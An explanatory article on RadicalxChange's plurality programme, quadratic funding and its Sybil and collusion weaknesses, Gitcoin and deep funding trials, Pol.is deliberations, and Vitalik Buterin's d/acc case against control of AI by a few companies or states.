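# RadicalxChange, plurality and d/acc in the debate over who controls AI

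## RadicalxChange, plurality and the record of quadratic funding

RadicalxChange is an international nonprofit that designs and tests methods for voting, funding and public deliberation. By its own account, the economist Glen Weyl founded it in 2018 after *Radical Markets*, the book he wrote with Eric Posner. Its listed board members in 2026 include Weyl, former Taiwanese digital minister Audrey Tang, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum.

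Weyl and Tang's programme, plurality, promotes technology that helps people and groups cooperate across their differences. Buterin's related programme, d/acc, favours technologies that protect people without centralizing power. Supporters now use both to argue against letting a few companies or states control advanced AI. Most of the practical evidence comes from smaller projects, mainly grant rounds for free software and consultations of a few dozen or a few hundred people.

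### What plurality means

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) described pluralism as a philosophy that helps diverse social and cultural groups flourish and cooperate with one another. He contrasted it with what he called monism. One kind of monism, atomism, treats isolated individuals as the basic units of society, and Weyl associated it with the usual defences of capitalism. Another, centralism, puts a single structure, such as the nation state, above every other group. He also rejected technocracy, the belief that one rational method can select the best social order. He thought AI, as its developers typically imagine it, represented "totalism", while blockchain projects leaned towards atomism.

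The principle with the most practical consequences is that support from several different groups should count for more than the same amount of support from one. Weyl's statistical argument for it starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a large crowd of independent judges is likely to find the truth. But people belong to "tribes" whose members share biases and so make the same mistakes. Agreement between tribes is therefore better evidence than agreement within one.

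Weyl himself pointed out that if close ties reduce the weight of people's votes, people have a reason to hide those ties. He hoped that in well-designed systems the benefits of having their memberships recognized would counter this incentive, but he had not demonstrated it. He also worried that experts could write rules that look neutral but favour their own interests.

### Quadratic voting and quadratic funding

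In quadratic voting, every participant receives the same budget of credits, and *n* votes on one issue cost *n*² credits. Someone with 100 credits can cast 10 votes on a single issue, or 5 votes on each of four. The first vote on an issue costs one credit, the second three and the tenth nineteen. Because the price rises steadily with each vote, a voter who stops when the next vote is no longer worth its price casts votes roughly in proportion to how much he or she cares about the issue.

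Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, carried the idea over from votes to money. Their problem was the free rider. Free software benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so each donor weighs only his or her own benefit and the project gets too little. Under their rule, quadratic funding, a project that receives gifts *c*₁, *c*₂, … *c*ₙ ends up with

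*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

and a sponsor pays the difference between *F* and the gifts themselves. Before any scaling to a limited budget, the rule gives these results:

| Gifts | Sum of the square roots | Project's total | Sponsor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 donors give $1 each | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| One donor gives $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |
| The same donor poses as ten people who give $10 each | 31.6 | $1,000 | $900 |

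The first row also shows why the rule makes sense. When one of the hundred donors adds a cent, the project's total rises by about a dollar, so she will keep giving until another dollar for the project is worth only a cent to her. If the other ninety-nine value the project as she does, that last dollar is worth one dollar to the group, which is the point where an economist would stop spending. Buterin and his co-authors proved the general result for donors who are selfish, act separately and ignore what the subsidy costs them. They also assumed that someone can verify who each donor is.

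No sponsor can pay unlimited subsidies. Gitcoin, a grants platform in the Ethereum community, adopted quadratic funding soon after it was proposed. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that Gitcoin calculates each project's subsidy by the formula, then scales them all up or down in proportion until they add up to the pool, usually $50,000 to $200,000. Suppose the pool is $5,400 and the only projects are the one with a hundred donors and the one with the impostor. Gitcoin would halve the subsidies of $9,900 and $900, so the impostor's project would get $450. If he had given honestly, the other project would have received the full $5,400.

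### Fake identities and collusion

Computer scientists call posing as several donors a Sybil attack. Splitting a gift equally among *n* false donors multiplies the project's unscaled total by *n*, so quadratic funding depends on reliable identity checks.

The damage can be very large where nobody checks voters' identities. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies crypto organizations whose members vote with tokens. Under quadratic voting, a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so anyone can gain votes by splitting tokens among more wallets. The researchers proved that fees on each wallet change the price of this attack but do not prevent it. Past a certain size, the attacker's votes again grow in proportion to money. They also replayed the ten most recent completed proposals at each of five organizations. At Uniswap, a crypto exchange,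 they estimated that about $75,000 would have captured a vote over $300 million, though nobody carried out that attack. These results show that the square root by itself will not restrain the rich on an anonymous network. They do not apply to votes among known people, such as the Colorado legislators who have used quadratic voting to set priorities.

Gitcoin's main defence is an identity score called Passport. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users had to link social media accounts and pay tokens. Giveth, a donation platform that ran two rounds for Gitcoin in late 2025, admitted donors who had either a Passport score above 50 or more than 15 "stamps". It also set a minimum donation.

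Real people can still collude, even if each has only one account. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) calculates the gain for two voters who each care about a different project. If each has *T* credits and votes alone, each project receives √*T* votes. If both voters split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project receives 2√(*T*/2) votes, which is √2 times as many, or about 41 percent more.

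Miller and his co-authors found a deeper fault, which arises even when nobody colludes. They proved that quadratic funding gives projects too much money when donors care about one another. Suppose one project helps two people and another helps only one, with each person benefiting equally. If that one person has many friends who donate out of kindness, the second project can take nearly the whole pool, though it does half as much good. RadicalxChange has admitted the same problem in its early work, writing that "the basic premises were often too individualistic". It renamed quadratic voting and funding "plural" voting and funding, and proposed non-transferable tokens that would record which communities a person belongs to. Donors who shared a token would attract less matching money.

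Gitcoin adopted a simpler version of the discount, which Miller and colleagues designed. Their formula compares groups of donors two at a time and adds to the subsidy only when a project has support from members of each. Since Gitcoin knew little about its donors, the designers treated everyone who had given to the same project as a group. From late 2023, 32 of 38 rounds used the new formula or a blend of it with the old one, and those rounds paid out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. The designers interviewed eight volunteer round managers, who all thought the new formula distributed money better. This evidence is favorable but weak, since the designers were asking about their own formula. Four of the eight feared that the change would discourage participation, because a small gift no longer reliably brought in a large match. One pointed out that donors who independently reach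 the same conclusion about good projects now lose influence for agreeing. This complaint identifies the weak point in Weyl's statistical argument, which is that a formula based only on the pattern of gifts cannot distinguish a clique from a set of careful judges.

### Gitcoin's record and deep funding

RadicalxChange's *The mechanisms, and where they've been tried* reports that Gitcoin Grants has distributed more than $60 million. The sum shows that sponsors will let quadratic funding allocate substantial budgets, but not whether the best projects got the money. Six of the eight managers interviewed, who were among the people closest to the system, said that the original formula disproportionately rewarded the most popular projects.

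Buterin (2025) made the same criticism in *d/acc*, arguing that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest in which projects must spend much of their effort campaigning. Applications that people see and use attract donations, while the obscure software components those applications depend on get nothing.

Buterin's proposed remedy is deep funding. It replaces the question "how valuable is this project?" with smaller ones, because people answer large questions badly. He cites a study in which respondents offered roughly $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. A deep funding juror instead judges whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much. Jurors answer only a small random sample of these questions. Anyone may submit an AI model that answers all of them, and the final allocation comes from the mix of models that best fits the jury's answers.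 In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta turned this into a prediction market, where traders and their models bet on what a jury would decide.

Gitcoin assigned $350,000 to a deep funding round in its 24th series of grants. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status update on Gitcoin's forum, explains how money would reach the background projects. If the market allocates a tenth of the pool, or $35,000, to a piece of software and puts the original share of its value at 80 percent, the software keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to the components it relies on.

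The results so far are modest. At the time of the update, 50 people had made about 500 evaluations of 98 code repositories and their components, and traders had staked $1,500. With so little trading, the split may largely depend on the opening prices, which came from the winning model of an earlier trial. A committee of three chooses which evaluations count, although the scheme was meant to avoid committees. The organizers planned to settle the final allocations only when Gitcoin's next series of grants ended.

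The jury has been the harder problem. Allan Niemerg, who rebuilt the jurors' software, reported in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40 percent of the time about which of two projects deserved the higher rank, compared with the 50 percent expected from random answers. They also exaggerated the differences between projects. The typical juror called one project five times as valuable as another, while the answers taken together fitted a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, and after the organizers reconciled all the answers, Solidity stood to receive about a quarter of the money.

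Niemerg's new version shows jurors a summary of each project and a model's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, but Buterin wanted people to steer and AI to do the work, and a suggested answer blurs that division. Only about 20 people completed the process in three months, and Niemerg concluded that motivation was the main obstacle. He would require every funded project to supply a juror, but the jurors would then come from projects competing for the same money.

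Quadratic funding has continued alongside its intended successor. *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* reports that 1,286 donors gave $36,657 in the two late-2025 rounds. Their donations directed $300,000 in matching money among 64 projects, about eight dollars for every dollar given. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports another large round that May, with 134 eligible projects.

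### Pol.is and the deliberations of 2026

RadicalxChange's recent projects mostly concern opinions, and their main tool is Pol.is, an open-source program for large discussions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software groups people by their voting patterns and then finds statements that have support in more than one group. Programmers call this kind of ranking a bridging algorithm. If one camp has 80 people and another has 20, a statement that pleases everyone in the larger camp and no one in the smaller has 80 percent support, but a bridging algorithm ranks it below a statement that pleases 60 percent of each camp. Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts, applies a similar test. Buterin regards Community Notes as the version for hostile environments and Pol.is as the version for reasonably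 cooperative ones.

In June and July 2026 RadicalxChange and its partner AMPLIFY used Pol.is in a bitter local debate over how densely Sydney should build. RadicalxChange's *Sydney Density Deliberations* (2026) combines two different samples. AMPLIFY surveyed 2,535 people across Australia, of whom 73 percent held views on density that depended on the conditions. The deliberation involved 172 Sydney residents, first 22 who were already active for or against development and then 150 chosen to reflect the same neighbourhoods. They voted on 392 statements in all, ranked priorities by quadratic voting and talked in small video groups.

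Both sets of residents put public transport first. In the cluster most sceptical of tall buildings, 75 percent wanted a halt to massive high-rise, but 81 percent accepted high-rise in certain areas if it came with affordable housing. RadicalxChange gives most prominence to the finding that nine in ten engaged opponents would accept a development they disliked if their community had real power over what gets built. Those opponents were only some of the 22, so the figure comes from a handful of people. Surveys before and after found that positions barely shifted. The sides did change how they saw each other, and 93 percent of the representative group found more common ground than they had expected.

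A second trial dealt with AI directly. RadicalxChange's *Can AI See Me?* (2026) announced a 45-minute online session on 6 July, an official side event of the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It began with testimony from faith leaders. Participants then discussed what AI governance would need to do so that everyone in the room "felt seen by AI", and Pol.is stayed open for another 24 hours.

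Thirty-nine people voted on 84 statements, and RadicalxChange published the tallies. On one statement, 32 of 33 voters agreed that communities need a real way to challenge how an AI represents their tradition. The software also grouped voters into two blocs that differed on whether communities should be able to build or shape AI tuned to their own values. In the larger bloc 18 of 21 agreed, while in the smaller one only 4 of 13 did, and most of that bloc passed on this subject. One participant submitted the statement "I don't want to feel seen by AI", and 17 of 33 agreed, an uncomfortable answer to the organizers' question. A working group condensed the material into ten principles. Seventeen people, each with 99 credits, then ranked the principles, and protection from surveillance and protection from manipulation tied for first place.

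A trial like this can reveal, in two days and at little cost, a disagreement or an objection to the question itself that a panel of experts might have missed. It cannot establish what religious believers want, because anyone could register and the organizers had written the most popular statement beforehand. It also did not test whether AI developers would comply with the ten principles, or whether the principles would make a powerful system safe. The organizers delivered the principles to the UN secretariat as advice. Because the vote was not binding, nobody had much reason to pack it with false participants. A binding vote on what AI companies may build would create that reason, and some of those with the most at stake could easily afford the attack that Bennett and colleagues priced at $75,000.

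## What Buterin's 2023 essay took from plurality

Buterin had reviewed several of Gitcoin's early grant rounds before he introduced d/acc. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) uses what he learned from them as one argument for d/acc, alongside others from history, cryptography and public health. Plurality influenced only a few passages of the essay.

### The argument for d/acc

Buterin was replying to the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "techno-optimist manifesto" had appeared the month before and called for faster technological progress driven by markets. He agreed with much of it. He pointed out that even the world wars look small beside the general rise on a chart of life expectancy over the last century, and he thought delaying technology by a decade would be very harmful. But he held that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit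 will not lead in the right direction by itself. The ozone layer, for instance, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

He was also partly sympathetic to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the movement for faster technological progress in general. He shared its impatience with slow drug approvals but distrusted its enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to assume that the United States would always be dominant and in the right. Many AI safety plans also troubled him, because they would give a small group extreme, opaque power and trust it to behave well. That month, OpenAI's five-member board had tried to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had refused to explain itself until employees threatened to leave.

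Buterin's fear about AI and power starts from a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could not be everywhere or watch everyone, so people far from the capital kept some freedom. Modern transport made distance less of a protection, and Buterin argued that AI may remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. If OpenAI could serve over 100 million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might control a whole country in a similar way. Robot armies would also replace the soldiers who might refuse an order. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, he gave Russia as a present-day example. The authorities there let a protest go ahead, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and come for them at night days or weeks later.

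Buterin also ran polls on three online platforms, asking whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by ten years for everyone or monopolized by a single group with a ten-year head start. He named three possible monopolists: a company, a government and a multinational body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. He inferred that licensing schemes meet resistance because they leave AI to fewer developers. He suggested that the public might prefer an outright ban on the most advanced research, with compulsory open source for the models that remained legal. The polls are weaker evidence than their unanimity suggests, because the samples were small, most respondents were presumably Buterin's own followers, and nobody could vote for unrestricted development.

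His alternative was to develop technologies that make protection easier than attack. The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and *My techno-optimism* connects the first three by arguing from history that free government survives more easily where attack is difficult. Switzerland leaves great power to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and Buterin credits its mountains with much of its survival. He contrasts it with the Eurasian steppe, where invaders could ride in from any side and free government did badly. These examples make the claim plausible but don't establish it, because he selected them and does not compare a larger set of countries.

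He divided defensive technology into four fields:

- **Physical defence** includes systems that shoot down missiles, but Buterin thought more highly of equipment that keeps people alive when supply chains fail. He expected broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the initial blasts and radiation.
- **Biological defence** includes cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that people can make locally and take as a nasal spray.
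- **Cyber defence** relies heavily on cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a woman prove that she is a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is.
- **Information defence** deals with scams and falsehoods, where reasonable people may disagree about who the attacker is. Buterin's main example was Community Notes, which brings this field closest to plurality.

### Negative contributions at Gitcoin

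The strongest link between the essay and plurality is an experiment with quadratic funding that went badly. In January 2020 Gitcoin's fourth round offered $125,000 in matching money to technology projects and $75,000 to media projects. Gitcoin counted 1,115 donors and 230 projects. A Twitter account, @antiprosynth, led the media projects in the first few days. Its owner promoted Ethereum and argued with supporters of Bitcoin. The account's projected subsidy passed $20,000 before falling to $11,316. Donors also argued over a grant for a private Telegram chat, according to The Defiant's *ethereans are disrupting donations*.

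In his review of the round, Buterin compared the rule to a financial market without short selling, where a few enthusiasts can push up a price and sceptics cannot push it down. Weyl had argued that quadratic voting resists bandwagons because a prominent option attracts more votes both for and against it, but Gitcoin donors could only vote in favour. Buterin also worried that a community might pay for something that benefits its own members at everyone else's expense, as governments do when they hire people to argue for them online. He later observed that a completely neutral version of quadratic funding would fund both sides of a war.

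The next day he proposed a remedy in *Negative votes in quadratic funding*. Each donor would choose whether a contribution counted for a project or against it. If two people give *x* and *y* in support and a third pays *z* in opposition, the project receives

(√*x* + √*y* − √*z*)²

or nothing, if the sum inside the brackets is negative. Suppose two supporters give $25 each. The project would normally receive (5 + 5)² = $100. If an opponent then pays $16, it receives (5 + 5 − 4)² = $36, and the matching money it loses goes to other projects.

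Buterin argued that the original rule was unfair to opponents. In a quadratic vote among five candidates, a voter can put one a full vote behind the rest by casting a single vote against that candidate, which uses one credit. Without negative votes, she must cast one vote for each of the other four, which uses four credits.

The proposal needed a correction to work with a variant of quadratic funding that Buterin had designed to limit collusion. The variant calculates a subsidy for each pair of donors and caps it. Each opponent contributes a negative square root, and multiplying two negatives gives a positive, so opponents could have raised the subsidy of a project they disliked. He preferred to calculate one subsidy from the supporters alone, *s*₊, and another from the opponents as though they had been supporters, *s*₋, and then pay (√*s*₊ − √*s*₋)².

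Gitcoin tried negative contributions that spring, in its fifth round. Buterin reported in his 30 April retrospective (published on HackerNoon as *reviewing the gitcoin grants round 5*, 2020) that very few people used them and that they had a negligible effect on the results. They still caused anger, and some donors made sure to give money to every project that had received one. Gitcoin later wrote that the experiment "didn't fare well".

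At the time, Buterin wrote that some filter against bad projects would have to exist in the long run, and he suggested hiding negative contributions from view. Before the trial, he had also proposed that an appointed board could screen projects and let donors choose among the rest. That June, Buterin and Mancini (2020) discussed the five rounds for RadicalxChange in *Quadratic Funding in Ethereum*, including how the funding method affected people's sense of belonging to a community.

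By 2023 Buterin saw the episode as a small case of a general problem. In *My techno-optimism* he argues that decentralized groups are much worse at responding to harms than at rewarding benefits. Mob justice is the familiar example, and even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board. One answer is tolerance, which Buterin thinks is a large part of why freedom is valuable. Where tolerance is unrealistic, he turns to defensive technology. If vaccines arrive quickly, for instance, the public has less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

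This passage directly connects quadratic funding to d/acc in Buterin's own words, and the lesson he draws is about the limits of quadratic funding. The evidence for so general a lesson is thin. Hardly anyone used the negative contributions, and they had lasted only one round when he wrote his assessment. The original problem also shrank without them. @antiprosynth's income fell from $13,813 in round 4, including both donations and the subsidy, to $5,350 in round 5. Donors told Buterin that they had meant the earlier sum as thanks for years of work, and they then gave to someone else. Community Notes, which the same essay discusses, is a counterexample because its volunteers pass negative judgements on other people's posts without a central board. They may succeed because a correction needs support from people who usually disagree, a safeguard that the negative contributions lacked.

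### Pol.is and the appeal to pluralists

Buterin discusses Pol.is in a separate passage of *My techno-optimism*. He concedes there that he could be "justifiably accused of shoehorning" such tools into a scheme about defence, because they help well-meaning people agree rather than protect people from attackers. He calls this kind of help "democracy acceleration".

His example is Ethereum, where a fairly small group of developers decides most technical changes in regular calls. For disputes about money or basic values, the community had earlier used Carbonvote, a poll that weighted votes by how much of Ethereum's currency each person held, which let a few rich holders dominate. Buterin proposed a new version that would also count other signs of membership, such as Gitcoin's identity scores and proof of attendance at events. His proposal is close to Weyl and Tang's view of people as members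 of many groups at once. He added in one sentence, without proposing a design, that similar tools could make the institutions that work on AI more democratic.

Weyl's name appears only near the end of the essay, where Buterin explains to readers with eight different outlooks how d/acc fits what they already believe. He tells a pluralist "in the Glen Weyl sense of the term" that d/acc can easily include plurality's interest in better technology for democratic coordination. He tells effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, that d/acc is "a re-branding" of their own idea. He therefore presents d/acc as compatible with plurality but derived from effective altruism. Appealing to so many groups has a drawback, which Buterin acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. He said that when he publishes a vision, people in Ethereum tend to change perhaps a tenth of what they do and redescribe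 the rest as part of it.

Buterin never names RadicalxChange or Tang in the essay, and he does not thank Weyl or Tang. *My techno-optimism* thanks eight individuals and volunteers at Balvi, Buterin's pandemic research fund. The eight include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on AI risk. Acknowledgements usually list people who commented on a draft, so the absence of Weyl and Tang is only weak evidence about where the ideas came from.

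### The other sources of d/acc

Buterin said he was rebranding differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He cited a 2022 account of the idea by researchers at Oxford. D/acc takes its basic structure from this idea, and Buterin mainly added a stronger emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

Buterin's distrust of central control owes much to cryptocurrency, whose founders wanted money and communications that no government or company could shut down. He told 80,000 Hours that the crisis at OpenAI helped prompt the essay, and that he had wanted to make sure his beliefs about crypto and AI safety rested on compatible assumptions. Ethereum developers had also been asking him what their work was for when AI was changing so fast. His personal history played a part too. He told the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that he came from "Mother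 Russia" after Wiblin attributed his own trust in authority to a comfortable Australian childhood.

The essay's material on disease draws on work funded by a windfall. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, gave Buterin a large share of their tokens, and he passed many of them on to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India. He expected the fund to raise at most $25 million from them, but it raised $470 million and spent over half on the emergency and on India's medical infrastructure. Another part of the money went to Balvi, which requires its projects to be open source, and the essay's section on biological defence includes a long list of work that Balvi had funded.

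Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, written two days after the essay appeared, described it as a synthesis of many ideas that people often think are in tension. That describes the essay better than tracing it to a single source would. Without quadratic funding, Community Notes and Pol.is, the essay would still contain the fear of AI-assisted dictatorship, the polls, the argument from Switzerland and three of the four fields of defence. It would lose one of its reasons for preferring protection to punishment, and most of what "democratic" means in practice. Plurality therefore shaped those parts of d/acc rather than the whole. Buterin had also helped develop plurality's ideas himself, having invented quadratic funding with Weyl and Hitzig.

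### Buterin's assessment of plurality in 2024

Nine months later, Buterin (2024) discussed plurality in the depth that the earlier essay lacks. *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* reviews Weyl and Tang's book *Plurality*, to which he had contributed an example from physics. This time he thanked both Weyl and Tang at the top.

Buterin most readily accepts Weyl and Tang's claim that institutions should take account of the connections between people. Weyl and Tang argue that 10,000 votes cast independently partly cancel out, so they have only as much effect as 100 votes cast together. They would therefore give a bloc of *N* coordinated voters only √*N* votes. But people will hide their ties, as Weyl had already recognized. Buterin's solution is to infer these ties from the votes. Each pair of voters shares one vote and divides it among the issues on which the two agree.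 In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie agree on almost everything, while David and Eve agree only in opposing proposal C. In an ordinary count, C passes by three votes to two. Under the paired count, C fails because the three allies have spread their shared votes over many issues and have only 11/12 of a vote left for C, while David and Eve put a whole vote against it.

He also found a case in which plurality could improve d/acc. In 2024 Google announced that Android phones would listen for fraud during calls and warn the user, without sending any data off the phone. Buterin thought this was exactly the kind of technology he had asked for. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, saw it as a step towards more oppressive monitoring. Weyl preferred Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that lets users turn separate filters on and off. If its makers added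 a filter that treated some political opinion as dangerous, users could leave it off and keep the fraud protection. D/acc favours defensive tools but does not settle who decides what counts as a threat, and Message Checker leaves much of that decision to the user.

Buterin's first doubt is about collusion. He told 80,000 Hours that under the original form of quadratic funding, two people who each put in a billion dollars could take almost the entire matching pool. His pairwise cap limits the damage, but an attacker's maximum gain still grows with the square of the number of accounts, so ten times as many accounts could extract a hundred times as much. He would like a rule that makes the gain grow only in proportion to the number of accounts, which he described as an open research problem.

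He was also unsure that plurality is one philosophy. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* he noted that a person can want voting rules to discount coordinated blocs and still believe that great works come from a single author. He thought the book described ideas as more or less diverse but not as better or worse, and he suggested adding prediction markets, in which people who forecast badly lose money. He also found the book's goals modest. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10 percent and lengthen life by two decades, whereas Buterin wants a future "10000x better than the present".

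Such rapid growth is a problem for pluralists because a small lead can turn into total dominance when progress keeps accelerating. Buterin answered that plurality has tools for this, including public funding of shared goods and rules that give the builders of very powerful things only partial ownership of them. He did not explain who would enforce partial ownership against a builder who was already dominant.

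Buterin ended the essay by recommending plurality as a complement to other political views, since people can use it to support opposite conclusions. Its principles favour any group that acts independently of the prevailing powers. Someone who thinks like-minded governments run the world may therefore welcome billionaires as a source of variety, while someone who thinks billionaires run it may want more active governments.

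## The case against control of AI by a few companies or states

In 2023, AI-assisted dictatorship was one of several worries behind d/acc. By the end of 2025, Buterin had developed that worry into a general account of why power concentrates and how societies might spread it again. A year later, he was using that account to argue against some of the people most concerned about AI safety.

### Why d/acc needs all its parts

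In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin asked what would go wrong if his programme left out defence, decentralization or acceleration.

Spreading powerful technology without caring about defence may prevent a world dictatorship. But where attack is easy, catastrophe is a constant danger, and someone can pose as a protector and then stay in charge for good. When control is centralised in the name of safety, the centre is often the source of the danger. Buterin gave the example of Covid, writing that research funded by several large governments may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. A society that gives up on acceleration loses the benefits of growth, and whoever finds a deniable way to cheat gets ahead.

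The Covid examples show that central authorities can fail badly, but not that they usually do. The origin of the pandemic is unresolved, and the World Health Organization also led the campaign that eradicated smallpox. Buterin acknowledged that nuclear non-proliferation, a harder case for his view, has been a success so far, but he argued that such restraint cannot work forever. Non-proliferation has lasted more than half a century, so the practical question is whether AI is as easy to restrict as enriched uranium.

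### How a lead grows

Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) starts from economies of scale. If size brings any advantage, a company with twice the resources of another will make slightly more than twice as much progress, and a year later it might have 2.02 times the other's resources. If the ratio kept growing by 1 percent a year, a two-to-one lead would take about 70 years to become four-to-one, or about seven years if AI made everything happen ten times as fast.

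Buterin gave two reasons why leads did not usually grow without limit in the past. First, large organizations were hard to run, because orders had to travel long distances and officials and managers had interests of their own. Second, knowledge, technology and control spread from leaders to everyone else, a process called diffusion. Workers took their skills to new employers, and rivals bought products and took them apart.

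Buterin thought recent technology had weakened both checks. Automation lets a small group run a large operation without persuading thousands of employees to cooperate. Customers can use closed products but can't study or change the technology in them. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a website, for example, never has a copy of the model. He concluded that societies can no longer count on diffusion to happen by itself and must require more of it.

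The figure of 2.02 is illustrative rather than measured, and some evidence from AI goes against the argument. Buterin had noted in *d/acc* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a state-of-the-art model for only $6 million. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Followers can therefore sometimes catch up cheaply without a law to help them. But this depends on a few companies continuing to publish, and followers have less to copy when a leader keeps its best model for internal use.

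Required diffusion would have to be enforced, and a state strong enough to make the largest AI companies share their technology would itself be a centre of power. Buterin pointed out in *d/acc* that governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and they would have the same reason to exempt them from sharing. Required diffusion therefore looks like a more promising check on companies than on states.

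### Taxes and interoperability

One of Buterin's policy remedies is a tax on proprietary products that falls as their makers share the underlying technology. He had suggested the principle a year earlier, when he discussed who should be liable for harm done by AI. He wrote that the law could put a "tax" on control, so that people who keep control of what they build must use, say, 20 percent of that control for public purposes, while people who give up control would be exempt.

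He also proposed Harberger taxes on intellectual property. Under a Harberger tax, named after the economist Arnold Harberger, an owner declares what an asset is worth, pays a yearly percentage of that value, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. At a rate of 5 percent, a company that values a patent at $100 million pays $5 million a year. If it declares only $20 million, it pays $1 million, but a rival can buy the patent for $20 million.

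The right tax rate makes honesty the owner's best policy. Let *v* be what the asset is really worth to the owner, *p* the declared price, *t* the tax rate and *q*(*p*) the chance that someone buys at that price within the year. The owner's expected gain is

*q*(*p*)(*p* − *v*) − *tp*

If the owner sets the price *p* at *v*, what the asset is worth to them, a small increase in *p* changes their gain at the rate *q*(*v*) − *t*, where *q*(*v*) is the yearly chance of a sale at that price and *t* is the tax rate. When the two are equal, the owner has no reason to overstate or understate the value.

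Weyl and Posner had promoted this tax in *Radical Markets*. RadicalxChange now calls its version plural ownership, in which a steward holds an asset for a limited time and pays a recurring public fee. It has tried this in a pilot with Serpentine Arts Technologies, but an art project is very different from an AI company. If the market leader bought an underpriced patent, the tax would increase concentration. A company forced to sell a model's weights could also keep a copy of the file, along with the staff who know how to make the next model.

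Buterin's second approach, adversarial interoperability, needs less help from governments. It means building a product that works with someone else's without the owner's permission. For example, a programmer could write an alternative app for a social network that shows the same posts in a different order. Users could then stop using the company's app and still keep in touch with their friends on the network.

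AI developers have a close equivalent in distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Leading American companies object to it, and their supporters call some Chinese developers "distillation attackers". Buterin (2026) writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* that he finds that insult hard to take seriously.

 

### What plurality adds to antitrust and open source

Plurality is Buterin's third approach. Antitrust law can break up or restrict a company, and open source lets everyone use and change software, but neither gives small organizations a way to act together on a large scale. If scale brings advantages, a hundred separate groups with good software will still lose to one company that coordinates the same resources. Plurality is meant to let those groups cooperate while remaining separate.

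RadicalxChange's work with news publishers is the clearest example. Each publisher serves its articles to AI systems from its own servers, for payment and on its own terms, and joins other publishers to bargain collectively. RadicalxChange runs the project in Indonesia with AMSI, a network of over 500 news outlets, and has partners in Denmark and Uruguay. Antitrust law would not create such an alliance and might forbid one in some countries, because competitors who set prices together can look like a cartel. Open source would not create one either, since the publishers want to be paid. The project shows that publishers will organize, but RadicalxChange gives no figure for what AI companies have paid them, so it is not yet clear that they have gained much bargaining power.

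Open source can also suit companies that are already dominant. Scott Alexander noted in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta had all signed a letter in favour of open-weight models. These models still need chips and data centres, which several of the signatories sell or rent out.

### RadicalxChange's own position

Weyl and his collaborators argued against centralized AI two years before d/acc. Orange Pill Wiki's *Plurality Paradigm* traces plurality to *How AI Fails Us*, a 2021 paper by Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen, Weyl and others. They argued that AI developers wrongly treat intelligence as something a machine can have by itself, when it grows out of relations between people. In their view, this mistake leads developers to imitate and replace humans, and puts resources and decisions in the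 hands of an engineering elite. *How AI Fails Us* calls on funders to support many projects that help people cooperate, with Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy as models. RadicalxChange was already three years old, so the paper is better described as the origin of plurality's view of AI than of its voting and funding methods.

RadicalxChange still contrasts plurality with the "Singularity", a future in which AI makes human contributions obsolete, but less of its newest programme is devoted to disputing that powerful AI will arrive. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026), written for a coalition of 23 people, describes "reverse alignment". While alignment means making AI pursue goals compatible with human values, reverse alignment means rebuilding institutions, laws and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share its benefits. Tang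 has described it as reshaping institutions to resemble distributed tools such as the internet.

Weyl and his co-authors opened with an example of how few people control the best models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

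Their argument about state power resembles Buterin's proverb about the distant emperor. Investigating a citizen or drafting a regulation used to take so much work that officials could pursue only a limited number of people at once. AI removes much of that work, which mostly benefits the executive because it runs the government's agencies. They would therefore require permanent records of government decisions made with AI, give citizens public legal AI models to help them contest those decisions, and rebuild the expertise that legislatures have lost. The US Congress, for example, closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

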